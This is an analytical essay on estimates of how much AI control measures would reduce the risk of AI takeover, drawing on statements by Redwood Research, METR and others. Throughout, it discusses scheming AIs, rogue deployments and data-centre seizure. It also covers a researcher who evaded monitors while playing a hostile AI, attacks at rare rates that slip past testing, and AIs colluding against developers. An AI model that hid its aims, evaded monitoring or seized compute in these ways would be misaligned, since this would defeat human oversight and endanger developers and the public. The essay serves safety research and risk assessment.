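# How Much AI Control Would Reduce the Risk of AI Takeover: The Estimates and Their Conditions

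## What AI control is and what a risk-reduction estimate measures

AI control is an approach to AI safety in which developers put measures in place that should prevent a catastrophe even if an AI is misaligned (its aims conflict with those of the people it works for) and tries to defeat the measures. Alignment, the older line of research, aims to create AI that does not want to act against its developers or users. The AXRP podcast episode *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (2024) describes aligned AIs as not wanting to take over the world and controlled AIs as unable to do so even if they tried.

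In practice, control means using other AI models to monitor the AI's work, limiting the AI's permissions, and having humans review its most suspicious actions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the field similarly, and adds that developers should regularly test whether a given combination of measures would hold against an AI deliberately trying to get past it.

Suppose an AI company gives a research problem to an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own. The agent writes code, runs experiments, reads the results and produces a paper, or perhaps data for training a later model. This work requires access that no company would give an outsider. If alignment has worked, the agent has no hidden purpose and the access does no harm. Control is meant for the case where alignment has failed. A second model looks at each action the agent proposes and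 passes the oddest ones to a more expensive check, and a human reviews the few that still look wrong.

Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, the group most associated with AI control. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he imagined a company with perhaps 1,000 research staff and 100,000 copies of its newest AI, each running about 16 times faster than a person. The staff could check only a small fraction of what the copies do. A company worried about spies can have one employee check another, but copies of one model probably either all work against the company or none do.

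Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* treats alignment and control as two lines of defence, both of which must fail before an AI with hidden aims can cause a catastrophe. Control has the advantage that a company can test it without knowing the AI's aims. The company asks a red team (people who play the attacker) to find the best strategy available to the AI, and measures how often that strategy works. Redwood counts catching the AI in the act as a success for control. This is reasonable, because a company with proof that its model is hostile is in a very different position from one that only suspects it. However, the test doesn't measure whether the company would then stop using the model.

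### Scheming, takeover and conditional estimates

Control researchers mostly worry about scheming AIs, which behave well in order to gain power later and hide that aim. In the example above, a schemer would do honest research for months because a good record earns it wider permissions. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes scheming from other kinds of pretence, such as flattering trainers only because flattery gets high marks. A schemer is harder to find because it will behave well on any test that it recognises as a test of its motives.

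Carlsmith puts the chance of scheming at about 25% under certain conditions. He assumes that developers use standard methods to train a model that is somewhat better than humans, that the training includes long, varied, real-world tasks, and that the model pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. His figure is a conditional estimate, a risk figure that holds only if stated conditions are met. He thinks fairly simple changes to training might lower it and that more powerful models would raise it. Estimating the overall chance that some future model schemes also requires estimating how likely Carlsmith's conditions are and how likely scheming is if they fail. Nearly all claims about control are also conditional, because they assume that developers implement it well.

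AI takeover means misaligned AIs gaining lasting power over humanity against its will. It is narrower than "loss of control", the more common phrase in official documents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) repeats a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer oversee them, and active loss of control, in which AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight. Takeover is a form of active loss of control. The measures in the research-agent example would do little to stop a society from willingly handing over its decisions, so a probability for loss of control in general is a poor starting point for estimating how much risk AI control would remove.

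### The default path already contains some control

Estimates of takeover risk usually describe the default path, in which AI development continues with roughly the caution, competition and regulation that people now expect. This baseline isn't fixed, because companies already do some of what control researchers recommend.

*ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that FAR.AI and Redwood held in April 2026, reports that OpenAI monitors the traffic of its internal coding agents and that the coding tool Claude Code has a mode in which a model decides whether to permit each action. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the monitoring at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early that year. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic and played the part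 of a hostile AI got past existing monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It also concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to do what the researcher did.

The default path therefore includes some control, of mixed quality, and probably more of it in future. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* uses a different baseline, an AI that would pose a substantial risk "in absence of any safety measures". That baseline is good for designing safeguards, but confusing it with the default path produces wrong estimates of risk reduction.

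For example, suppose the risk of takeover is 40% with no control, 30% with the control that companies will apply anyway (the default path), and 20% with careful control. Careful control then halves the risk compared with no control, but reduces it by a third compared with the default path. If an advocate says, truthfully, that control halves the risk, a listener who estimates the risk on the default path at 30% may halve that and arrive at 15% instead of 20%. This counts some of control's effect twice, because the 30% already includes it.

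The baseline also changes over time. If all the leading companies improve their monitoring next year, the default path becomes safer and further control has less risk left to remove, even though control as a whole removes more risk than before. How far companies will go depends on how much time and money they are willing to give up for it, which also has to be forecast.

### Four different chances

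When somebody says that control would halve "the risk" (a halving is also Shlegeris's own example), the claim could concern any of four probabilities.

One is the chance that an AI schemes. In a talk titled *AI Control*, Shlegeris put this at 20% for AIs able to speed up AI research tenfold, 35% for AIs able to replace the best human experts at every task, and 55% for AIs with about a million times more effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) than those. Lowering these probabilities is the aim of alignment, not control.

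Another is the chance of catastrophe given that the AI schemes, and this is where control does its work. Shlegeris sets out the relation as a product:

P(doom and scheming) = P(scheming) × P(doom | scheming)

In P(doom | scheming), the upright bar means "given". He calls a model controlled if things will probably be okay even when the model is scheming. He deliberately leaves "doom" undefined and invites his listeners to pick whichever catastrophic outcome they like, so two people can agree on a figure for P(doom | scheming) while one is thinking of human extinction and the other of a stolen model.

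AIs might also seize the computers of the company that runs them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It found that the agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* gives a much more severe example, in which an AI secretly uses a quarter of a company's compute and can tamper with any job running there. This would give it effective control of the company's core operations.

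AIs that captured a data centre would not yet have achieved the fourth thing, takeover of the world. They would still have to get weapons, allies or much greater abilities, and defend what they gained against everyone else. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, said at *ControlConf 2026* that early models cannot take over the world directly, but that the data centres running them are a huge lever. Shlegeris similarly told 80,000 Hours that he fears a hacked data centre more than an escape, because an escaped AI starts with no money and few computers, whereas the company's own machines could run 100,000 copies.

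An example shows how these probabilities differ. Imagine 100 possible futures, with numbers chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. AIs scheme in 40 of them. In 20 of those 40, the schemers seize their company's computers, and 10 of these seizures end in a takeover of the world. In 2 more of the 40, schemers take over by some other route, such as sabotaging the safety work on the next model. AIs that were not scheming take over in another 8 futures. Carlsmith notes that an AI that cares only about its reward might still try to seize power to get it. In total, AIs take over in 20 of the 100 futures, or 20%. Given scheming, the chance of takeover is 12 in 40, or 30%.

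Any fall from that 20% can also be expressed as an absolute or a relative reduction. The absolute reduction is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is that difference as a share of the starting risk. Halving a 60% risk removes 30 points, while halving a 2% risk removes one. Two people who start from those estimates can therefore agree that control halves the risk but differ thirtyfold on the absolute reduction.

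| Halved quantity | Change | Takeover risk afterwards | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AIs scheme | 40% to 20% | 14% | 6 points | 30% |
| Chance of takeover given scheming | 30% to 15% | 14% | 6 points | 30% |
| Chance that AIs seize the company's computers | 20% to 10% | 15% | 5 points | 25% |
| Chance of world takeover | 20% to 10% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |

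"Halving" has the meaning a casual reader would expect only in the last row. To achieve that halving by acting on schemers alone, control would have to prevent 10 of the 12 takeovers that schemers cause, which is much harder than preventing half of them.

Halving the chance of scheming through better alignment and halving the chance of takeover given scheming through better control both lower the risk of takeover to 14%. Better alignment reduces the number of futures with schemers from 40 in 100 to 20, while better control leaves schemers at work inside the company in all 40, and the risk stays lower only as long as the control measures hold.

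The row on seized computers also depends on the generous assumption that the seizures prevented by control are typical. If control mostly stops clumsy attempts, and the AIs that get through are the ones most able to take over the world, then preventing half of the seizures prevents fewer than half of the resulting takeovers.

### Why all of these figures are judgments

No AI takeover has ever happened, so nobody can estimate the risk from past cases or by comparing companies that used control with companies that did not. There is little more data on scheming. METR found in the first half of 2026 that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them or appear to finish them, but outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Carlsmith calls his 25% a subjective probability, and Shlegeris presents his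 three percentages as his own estimates. Shlegeris also does not expect the uncertainty about scheming to be resolved before AIs do most of the research. He told 80,000 Hours that he would be surprised if companies could get the probability of scheming below 5% by then.

The chance of catastrophe given scheming is the most measurable of the four, because a red team can attack the actual safeguards with the actual model, but estimating it still takes a good deal of guesswork. Redwood Research estimates that if a control test directly showed a risk below 1%, the true risk given scheming would probably be about 5% to 20%, because the red team might have missed an attack or the AI might have hidden some of its abilities. Multiplying that range by Shlegeris's 35% estimate for AIs that can replace top experts gives a combined risk of just under 2% to 7%, a spread that comes entirely from judgment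 about how far to trust the test.

Official assessments do not fill the gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the lack of detailed threat modelling and of uncertainty estimates among its key evidence gaps, and finds too little evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities would scale up to a loss of control. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that drew on more than 100 participants from 11 countries, reports that expert opinion on loss of control within the next several years ranges from implausible to likely. It lists quantifying the chance that each leading control strategy succeeds as promising research, and gives the example of an MIT programme to measure the reliability of nested oversight, in which weaker AIs supervise stronger ones. However, it uses "control" for any monitoring and intervention after a system has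 been built, whether or not the system is trying to defeat it, so some of the resulting success rates may not apply to a schemer.

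## How high the risk is put before control is credited

There is no official figure for the risk of AI takeover, so any estimate of how much AI control could reduce it has to start from the personal estimates of a few forecasters and safety researchers. Many of these people work together. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, and five others wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario in which governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the two groups' figures agree, that is therefore only weak evidence that either is right.

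In a discussion with Shlegeris on *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35%. Redwood Research published the episode on 4 January 2026 after about five months of editing, so the estimate dates from roughly August 2025. Greenblatt has a good record on AI forecasts. He came second out of 413 entries in a ranking of AI forecasters for 2025, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. However, those forecasts were about questions that have since been settled, and nobody can score a takeover estimate in the same way.

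Greenblatt called his 35% "just unconditional", meaning that it averages over everything he thinks might happen, from governments slowing AI down to companies making almost no effort at safety. He put the chance of any catastrophic outcome at about 50%, which includes the 35% as well as outcomes such as people using AI to seize power and then ruling badly. He excluded from the 50% any takeover in which the AI turned out to behave fairly reasonably. He presumably excluded those cases from the 35% too, which would make it slightly lower than an estimate that counts every lasting takeover against humanity's will.

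### The risk under different plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (October 2025), Greenblatt broke down the risk of takeover by how hard the world tries to reduce it, using five levels of effort. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years for safety work, and Greenblatt puts the risk at 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company is two to nine months ahead of its rivals and spends that lead on misalignment. Plan D has only a small team inside the company, with limited compute. Plan E has almost no dedicated effort, and Greenblatt puts the risk at 75%.

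*AI 2040* uses a similar set of plans, and Eli Lifland, another of its authors, estimated the risk under each. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports his estimates as chances of avoiding misaligned takeover, which the table below converts into risks. The estimates assume that the US attempts the plan from early 2029. "Takeoff" is the time from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking over. The last column shows how likely each plan is to happen, according to five of *AI 2040*'s authors, including Greenblatt.

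| Plan | Takeoff | Takeover risk (Lifland) | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown agreed with China | about 6 years | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's AI programme to gain time | about 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 10–20% |
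| D: race at nearly full speed, at least 1% of resources on safety | about 1 year | 75% | 25–50% |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely, and Zvi describes it as the path the world is mostly still on.

An unconditional risk is the average of the risks under each plan, weighted by how likely the plans are:

P(takeover) = sum over all plans of P(plan) × P(takeover | plan)

The average of Lifland's risks, weighted by the middle of each range in the last column, is about 61%. The weights add up to about 90% because the remaining probability is for other outcomes, including an indefinite halt, which the calculation ignores. The figure is rough because it combines five people's odds with one person's risks, but the exact weights matter little. With Lifland's own 25% for Plan D, the average is 59%.

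Greenblatt is more optimistic. Hamamoto reports that Greenblatt puts the risk at 45% under Plan D and about 20% under Plan C, and gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening. Plan D therefore contributes about 13 percentage points to his overall estimate of 35%. The remaining 72% of futures would have to contribute the other 22 points, which would happen if, for example, about 15% of all futures were as bad as Plan E and the rest had an average risk of 20%. So his overall estimate is roughly compatible with his figures for the individual plans, although he gave them at different times.

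*AI 2040* gives widely differing estimates of the risk. Under Plan C, Greenblatt puts it at about 20%, while Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo both put it at roughly 70%. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo's estimate is 90%, twice Greenblatt's. Lifland's estimate falls by only 25 percentage points from Plan D to Plan B, so the estimated risk can depend more on the forecaster than on which of these plans the world follows. Lifland has little confidence in his exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

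### Why the gap between two plans is not the effect of control

Greenblatt's risk estimates for Plans D and C differ by 25 percentage points, but control may explain only part of that difference. A company following Plan C would probably use much more control than one following Plan D. It would also have months of lead time to use and do more alignment research, and its leaders would make sacrifices that the leaders in Plan D would refuse. Each of these other differences could lower the risk even if control stayed the same.

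According to Hamamoto, safety researchers put in about 200 person-years of work under Plan D and one million under Plan A, the two ends of the *AI 2040* table. Plan A also devotes 200,000 times as much computing power to safety, and its takeoff takes about six times as long. Lifland's risk estimate is 47 points lower under Plan A than under Plan D, but readers cannot tell from his figures how many of those points come from control.

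A worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (5 August 2026) has the same problem. The group suggests that outside assessors should estimate the risk each AI company is running and the government should cap it. For illustration, the group supposes that a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that this system could reduce it to around 40% while keeping the US ahead of China.

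Companies could satisfy the assessors partly through control, for instance by having AI models watch for rogue agents. They could also slow down, choose AI designs whose reasoning people can read, or give a named person the authority to withdraw a dangerous model. The 35-point fall is the combined effect of these measures.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, takes the 75% and the 40% as illustrative inputs and fits a model of AI development to them without mentioning control. In the model, AI progress stops for 12 months while safety research continues, and what the researchers learn makes every later system less dangerous. This lowers the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research to produce that result, so the model is not evidence that a real pause would work so well. But since a model can produce the same fall without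 control, the two figures alone don't show how much control contributed.

Asking forecasters to divide the gap into parts would only partly help, because the parts depend on each other. Extra time reduces the risk more if AIs can safely do alignment research during it, and control is supposed to make that safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hurried company runs a 45% risk. Extra time alone would reduce this to 38%, control alone to 37%, and both together to 20%. Control then removes 8 percentage points if the company stays in a hurry and 18 if it already has the extra time. To isolate the effect of control, a forecaster would have to estimate the risk of the same plan with and without the control measures, keeping everything else fixed.

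### Risk per year, per month and in total

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a June 2026 post from Redwood Research, Shlegeris writes that he expects AI companies to impose a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year. He gives these figures in an argument about regulation, where he doubts that governments will ever set a maximum yearly risk at such levels because officials who believed the numbers would do something far more drastic.

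It's unclear whether Shlegeris's figure applies to each company or to all of them together. Three companies that each imposed a 10% risk would together impose about 27%. If the figure applies to each company, it covers the risk from that company's own AIs (action risk) but not the risk that others cause a catastrophe if the company holds back (inaction risk).

A yearly risk of p over n years gives a total of

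P(total) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

so five years at 10% add up to 41%, and five years at 20% to 67%. This makes it easy to misread Shlegeris's numbers. Commenting on his 2023 talk *The current alignment plan and how we might improve it*, he said he had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is. There he seems to have meant the total, which would be a much lower risk than 10–20% every year.

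By the same formula, Greenblatt's 35% equals about four years at 10% a year or two years at 20%. He and Shlegeris could therefore both expect a few very dangerous years. They seem to disagree widely when the conversion assumes a longer period. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a collection of forecasts, calculates yearly risks by spreading risks by 2100 evenly over 75 years. On that scale, 35% is less than 0.6% a year, at least 17 times lower than Shlegeris's figure.

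The AI Futures Project also converts the 40% total in its example into an average of roughly 1% per company per month, assuming three leading companies and a takeoff of 18 months at full speed. The conversion is about right if the takeoff still lasts about 18 months under the new rules, which would give a total of 42%. If the rules stretched it to 30 months, each company would have to stay below about 0.6% a month to keep the total at 40%. For three companies, a risk of 1% a month each comes to about 30% a year, which is higher than Shlegeris's 10% or 20% a year.

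The risk would probably change over the course of a takeoff. The AI Futures Project thinks the early stages may be safer than the later ones. Gan models an 18-month takeoff and assumes that three quarters of the hazard (the monthly chance of catastrophe, added up over time) falls in the last three months. If the total risk is 75%, the risk is about 29% over the first 15 months and, if no catastrophe has happened by then, about 65% over the last three. A yearly risk estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless the forecaster says which year it covers.

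An estimate of the risk over the next few years depends on when dangerous AI arrives as well as how dangerous it is. Members of the AI Futures Project have median dates between 2027 and 2030 for AI that fully automates coding. Someone who expects it in 2030 could consistently think that the risk of takeover by late 2029 is low and that the total risk is very high.

Forecasters may also mean different moments by "takeover". AI Futures Project says it is hard to define when takeover becomes irreversible. The threshold could be when a company's chief executive can no longer switch off its data centre, or when more than a billion people have died. The group leans towards early thresholds because governments may lose the power to intervene long before a late one is reached. But a risk estimate based on the data-centre threshold could include cases where AIs seize a company's computers and then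 fail to take over the world.

### Control that the baselines already include

All of these figures already assume some control. Greenblatt's 35% reflects whatever he expects companies to do, and he knows the field well enough to expect some control. Shlegeris writes in the same June post that a few people inside AI companies, using techniques that need few resources, are reasonably likely to be an important source of risk reduction. His 10% or 20% a year is the risk he expects to remain after their work.

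The lowest risk estimates already assume the most control. Scott Alexander, who contributed to *AI 2040*, writes in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten that the plan's safety case rests primarily on control while the AIs are at about the level of top human experts. Companies would keep them in heavily guarded data centres, AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything they did, and humans would examine anything suspicious. Someone who took Lifland's 28% for Plan A and then subtracted the benefit of control would count most of that benefit twice. Plan E is the closest to a world without control, but it also has almost no alignment research, so Greenblatt's 75% for it is probably too high for a world that lacks only control.

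The size of the error depends on how much control the forecaster already expects. Let B be the stated risk, r the proportion by which careful control would reduce the risk compared with no control, and s the share of that reduction already included in B. Then

risk with careful control = B × (1 − r) / (1 − s × r)

Suppose careful control would halve the risk compared with no control. The risk under careful control then depends on how much control Greenblatt assumed in his 35% estimate. If he assumed none, careful control would lower the risk to 17.5%. If he included half the effect of careful control, the risk would be about 47% without control and 23% with careful control. If he expected companies to use careful control anyway, the risk would stay at 35%. Greenblatt did not say how much control he assumed, so nobody else can tell which result is closest.

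## What control proponents say it removes

To use the formula above, a forecaster needs a value for r, the proportional reduction from careful control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris have argued since 2024 that control would remove a good deal of risk, but they have seldom said how much, and they gave most of those numbers to illustrate arguments rather than as forecasts.

### A large reduction without a number

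In 2024 the two wrote for Redwood Research that AI companies could, with substantial effort, use control to "substantially reduce" the risk from early transformatively useful AIs. These are AIs that could make later AIs much less dangerous, probably by greatly speeding up research, perhaps 30 times. The risk is "intentional subversion", in which an AI deliberately gets round the safeguards and does something the company could not accept, such as hacking its data centre. The claim covers scheming AIs in a limited range of ability, at companies that treat control as a core priority.

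"Substantially" leaves a lot of room. A fall from 50% to 35% would qualify, and so would a fall from 50% to 5%.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris found the claim hard to justify briefly. They said their optimism came mostly from thinking through many cases and finding that an AI would struggle to beat every measure a careful company could afford. It also depended on weaker models, such as GPT-4, being too limited to scheme, so that a company could use them to watch stronger ones. They would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly colluding.

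The same post's one real estimate forecasts a 5% to 20% risk with control in place, given scheming and a very good test result. Calculating how much control reduces the risk also requires an estimate of the risk without control, which the post doesn't give. If schemers would cause a catastrophe half the time without control, then control removes 60% to 90% of the risk. If they would cause one a quarter of the time, it removes 20% to 80%.

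Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that researchers knew of about 40 fairly easy measures, and that a company that took all of them would probably not have much of a problem from AIs able to replace AI researchers. He did not estimate how much risk this would remove, and he was much less hopeful that companies would have the time or willingness to do it. He also thought that even automatically replacing the most suspicious 2% of an AI's actions would probably be a substantial improvement on doing nothing.

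### The fall from 30% to 15%

The closest thing to a value for r comes from the host of the same interview, Rob Wiblin. He and Shlegeris had been discussing a measure in which a second copy of an untrusted AI checks the first copy's work. Wiblin asked how useful it would be if such a mechanism halved the risk. Shlegeris replied that halving should have its ordinary meaning, so that an AI that previously had a 30% chance of taking over the company's data centre now has a 15% chance "or whatever", and he said that sounded pretty good to him.

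Shlegeris gave the 30% chance of AIs taking over a data centre, and the halving of that risk by this measure, as an example rather than a forecast. He had just told Wiblin that the outcome depends heavily on the kind of work the AI is doing. The example also covers a single measure, and a company would use several. Two measures that each halve the risk would leave 7.5% if they worked independently, but closer to 15% if they mostly stopped the same attacks.

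The example is also about control of a data centre, not of the world. Later in the interview, Shlegeris said his imagined company's 100,000 fast copies would do the work of about 1.6 million people. If each person could earn $1 million a year, their work would be worth $1.6 trillion, which he put at about 1% of the world's output. He therefore thinks that AIs holding a data centre would probably have to build more powerful AIs before they could take over, and would then face the risk that those AIs did not share their aims. The 30% and 15% are example figures for a data centre and should not be quoted as estimates of takeover risk.

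### Figures from the Redwood podcast

Shlegeris and Greenblatt did not estimate the overall reduction in their podcast either, but they gave two sets of figures that bear on it.

Shlegeris compared two uses of a monitor's suspicion scores. A company might have enough staff to review one action in 10,000. It could also discard the most suspicious 1% of actions and have the AI try again, which needs no staff. The company would then intervene in 100 times as many potential attacks, which Shlegeris said drastically improves safety in many toy models (simplified calculations with made-up numbers). The risk could fall by much more or much less than a factor of 100, depending on how many attacks fall within that 1%.

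Greenblatt estimated that if very powerful AI arrives within ten years, the chances are 5% for Plan A, 15% for B, 25% for C, 40% for D and 15% for E. Under Plan A, he would aim for a reasonable level of control up to AIs that beat top human experts. Under Plan B, the control might be makeshift, with a reasonable chance of failure, and under Plan C more makeshift still. Under Plan D, a small team would try to protect its own safety research and check logs after the fact, and might give up on preventing escapes. The conditions for the 2024 claim are most clearly met under Plan A, which has only a 5% chance by these odds, though some companies under Plans B and C might come close.

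The table sets out what each statement was about.

| Statement | Event | Condition | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control would "substantially reduce" risk (Redwood Research) | An early transformatively useful AI deliberately defeats the safeguards and does something unacceptable | Substantial effort by the company | 2024 | Judgment without a number |
| 5% to 20% risk remains (Redwood Research) | Catastrophe | The AI is scheming and tests show a risk below 1% | 2024 | Rough forecast |
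| Not very much of the problem remains (80,000 Hours) | Harm from misaligned AIs able to replace AI researchers | The company does about 40 things | 2025 | Judgment without a number |
| 30% falls to 15% (80,000 Hours) | AIs take over a company's data centre | A measure halves the risk | 2025 | Illustration |
| 90% chance of catching the AI first (80,000 Hours) | The company catches an attack before any attack succeeds | It catches 90% of attacks, and the first catch ends the contest | 2025 | Illustration |
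| 100 times as many interventions (Shlegeris and Greenblatt) | The company steps in when an action looks suspicious | It replaces 1% of actions as well as reviewing 0.01% | Recorded in 2025 | Illustration |

### Why many deployments need not add up to a high risk

A company will use its AI for many different jobs, and a small risk in each might seem to add up to near-certain disaster. If the AI attacked in all of 100 deployments, with a 10% chance of succeeding in each, at least one attack would almost certainly succeed.

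Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that this is the wrong calculation. If the company catches 90% of attacks and the first catch ends the contest, the first attack decides the outcome, and the AI has a 10% chance of winning however many deployments there are.

In practice many attacks would neither succeed nor lead to a catch. The AI might make a mistake, or the company might replace the harmful action without realising what it was. The AI can then try again. If each attack succeeds with probability s and leads to a catch with probability c, then

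P(success before a catch) = s / (s + c)

An AI that succeeds in 10% of attacks and gets caught in 90% therefore has the same overall chance of success as one that succeeds in 0.1% and gets caught in 0.9%. The second AI takes longer, about 100 attacks on average, to succeed or get caught. Shlegeris does not expect companies to catch anything like 90% of individual attacks, because staff can review so few actions that they would probably miss any particular one. He instead expects a lot of the safety to come from making most attacks fail, so that the AI has to keep attacking and risk getting caught each time.

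In a hypothetical example, staff catch 2% of attacks and the other 98% succeed, so the AI has a 98% chance of winning. If the company starts replacing suspicious actions, so that only 2% of attacks succeed and 96% fail without being caught, the AI's chance falls to 50%. If the company cuts successful attacks to 0.2%, the chance falls to 9%. The second improvement prevents far fewer successful attacks than the first but reduces the risk by a larger proportion, because by then the company usually catches the AI before an attack succeeds.

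The argument also assumes that the deployments are equally well defended. If the company catches 90% of attacks in 99 deployments but only 40% in the last one, an AI that picks a deployment at random has about a 10.5% chance of escaping detection. An AI that knows which deployment is weakest has a 60% chance. To use this argument, a company has to know the catch rate in its worst-defended deployment rather than the average.

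The company also has to catch the AI in time. If it reviews logs only after the AI has acted, the AI might launch several attacks before anybody sees the first. Three independent attacks, each with a 10% chance of success, would give the AI a 27% chance of succeeding at least once.

Slow sabotage is different because people may never clearly catch the AI doing it. Greenblatt told AXRP in 2024 that if people regularly look at 1% of an AI's actions and find nothing wrong, the AI can only rarely be doing anything they would recognise as bad. If it did 500 such things, a random 1% check would miss all of them less than 1% of the time, whereas it would miss a single decisive act 99% of the time. But people may not recognise bad research when they see it. Shlegeris imagined finding that an AI was 10% worse at alignment research than at similar work on AI capabilities, and doubted that this would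 persuade anyone of anything. The 90% in his example therefore applies only to attacks that would expose the AI once somebody looked closely.

### What happens after the company catches an AI

The argument depends most on the assumption that the AI gets no more attempts after it is first caught. If the developer changes nothing and the AI makes ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. After 100 attempts success is nearly certain, which is the result Shlegeris was arguing against.

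Greenblatt and Shlegeris have argued that catching a misaligned AI would help. In 2024 they wrote for Redwood Research that proof of serious misalignment would make a company far more likely to shut the AI down until the company had a credible solution. Greenblatt told AXRP that the company should stop and tell the world, since other developers would probably have AIs in a similar state. He hoped the world would then investigate and decide carefully when to resume, but admitted this might be too optimistic.

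Their other reason applies even if the company keeps using the AI. A company that has caught one attack can find out how close the attack came to succeeding and repair the weaknesses the AI relied on. It can also use the attack to train systems to detect the next one, where previously it had only harmless behaviour to train them on. Shlegeris told 80,000 Hours that a company that caught its AI on a Tuesday and kept using it might well feel safer on Wednesday than on Monday. He thought it reasonably plausible that even a few catches would make later escapes less likely to succeed.

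How much this helps depends on how much the company learns. The table below assumes that the AI has a 10% chance of success on its first attempt, that it gets up to ten attempts, and that the company catches every failed one. The rates of learning are invented.

| What the company does after a catch | Chance that the AI succeeds at least once |
|---|---|
| Stops using the AI | 10% |
| Has an even chance of stopping each time | 18% |
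| Continues, and each catch halves the next attempt's chance | 19% |
| Continues, and each catch cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth | 49% |
| Changes nothing | 65% |

A company that keeps using the AI can therefore still get much of the benefit of stopping if it learns quickly, but it loses most of that benefit if it learns slowly. The figures for companies that continue would be lower if the attempts were not independent, for example if the AI kept trying the same thing and failing for the same reason.

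Shlegeris doubts that companies would stop using a model they suspected. He told 80,000 Hours that a developer might continue because its competitors were more careless, or because other AIs had already escaped and the developer needed the model's help against them. Replacing the model might not help either, since he guessed that once one model had escaped, the next one its developer trained would have about an 80% chance of being misaligned too.

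He also expects that catching an AI scheming would change fewer minds than one might think. He supposed that he would already put the chance of misalignment at 30%, so becoming certain would only roughly triple his estimate. Somebody who started at 0.1% might still be sceptical. If both agree that the incident is 100 times more likely if the AI is scheming than if it is not, then by Bayes' rule his estimate rises from 30% to 98%, and the sceptic's rises from 0.1% to only 9%. If the sceptic runs the company, the company may well carry on. A rival company has a further excuse, because it could claim that the first company trained its AI to misbehave to bring regulation on everyone.

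Control could weaken the response to an attack by stopping it before it does any harm. Greenblatt raised this objection in a discussion with Shlegeris about whether control might backfire, arguing that an AI that fails early is less alarming than one that nearly succeeds. Shlegeris had some sympathy with the objection but thought other considerations outweighed it, mainly that control reveals attacks the company might otherwise never notice. Greenblatt added that successful alignment work also prevents alarming incidents, and does so without catching an AI in the attempt. I think Shlegeris is right where the company would otherwise miss the attack. The objection is stronger where the attack would have been obvious anyway and would have done limited damage.

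### How worst-case assumptions raise the measured risk

Control researchers deliberately assume a difficult opponent. *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a 2024 dialogue between Greenblatt and Oliver Habryka, calls it conservative to assume that AIs are misaligned and actively scheming. The researchers' assumptions go further than that, and most of them raise the measured risk above the risk from a typical misaligned AI.

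One reason a control evaluation can overstate the risk is that its red team looks for the best attack available. Greenblatt told AXRP that the red team should not try to guess which attack an AI would be likely to think of. Redwood Research also expects the red team to have more time than the AI and to know more about the safeguards. The red team can learn from a failed attack and try again, whereas an AI that fails may not get another chance. Suppose the best attack succeeds 20% of the time, but a scheming AI would find it only half the time and would otherwise use one that succeeds 4% of the time. The evaluation would put the risk at 20%, but the true figure would be 12%.

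Researchers also tend to assume the AIs all work together. In his discussion with Shlegeris, Greenblatt said that control work often focuses on the worst kind of failure, in which every AI above some level of ability is conspiring against its developers. He contrasted this with AIs that become misaligned by imitating stories about misaligned AIs in their training data. He thought those would probably be easier to detect and less likely to collude or have stable long-term aims.

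A third assumption, which can greatly affect the estimate, is that an AI can choose to misbehave extremely rarely. Shlegeris gave 80,000 Hours the example of a model that runs a million times in testing and a billion times in use. If it misbehaves once in every 100 million runs, it has about a 1% chance of misbehaving during testing but will do so about ten times in use. If it cannot keep its rate below one in 10,000, it will misbehave about 100 times during testing, giving the company plenty of chances to notice. Shlegeris said that the models of the time probably could not manage such low rates. He mostly ignored this limitation to be conservative, a habit he attributed partly to having once expected companies to use control in formal safety cases.

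Even with these assumptions, the real risk can be higher than the test result. Greenblatt and Shlegeris adjust a measured risk of under 1% upwards, so they judge that, at least for results this low, the danger of a faulty test outweighs the caution built into it.

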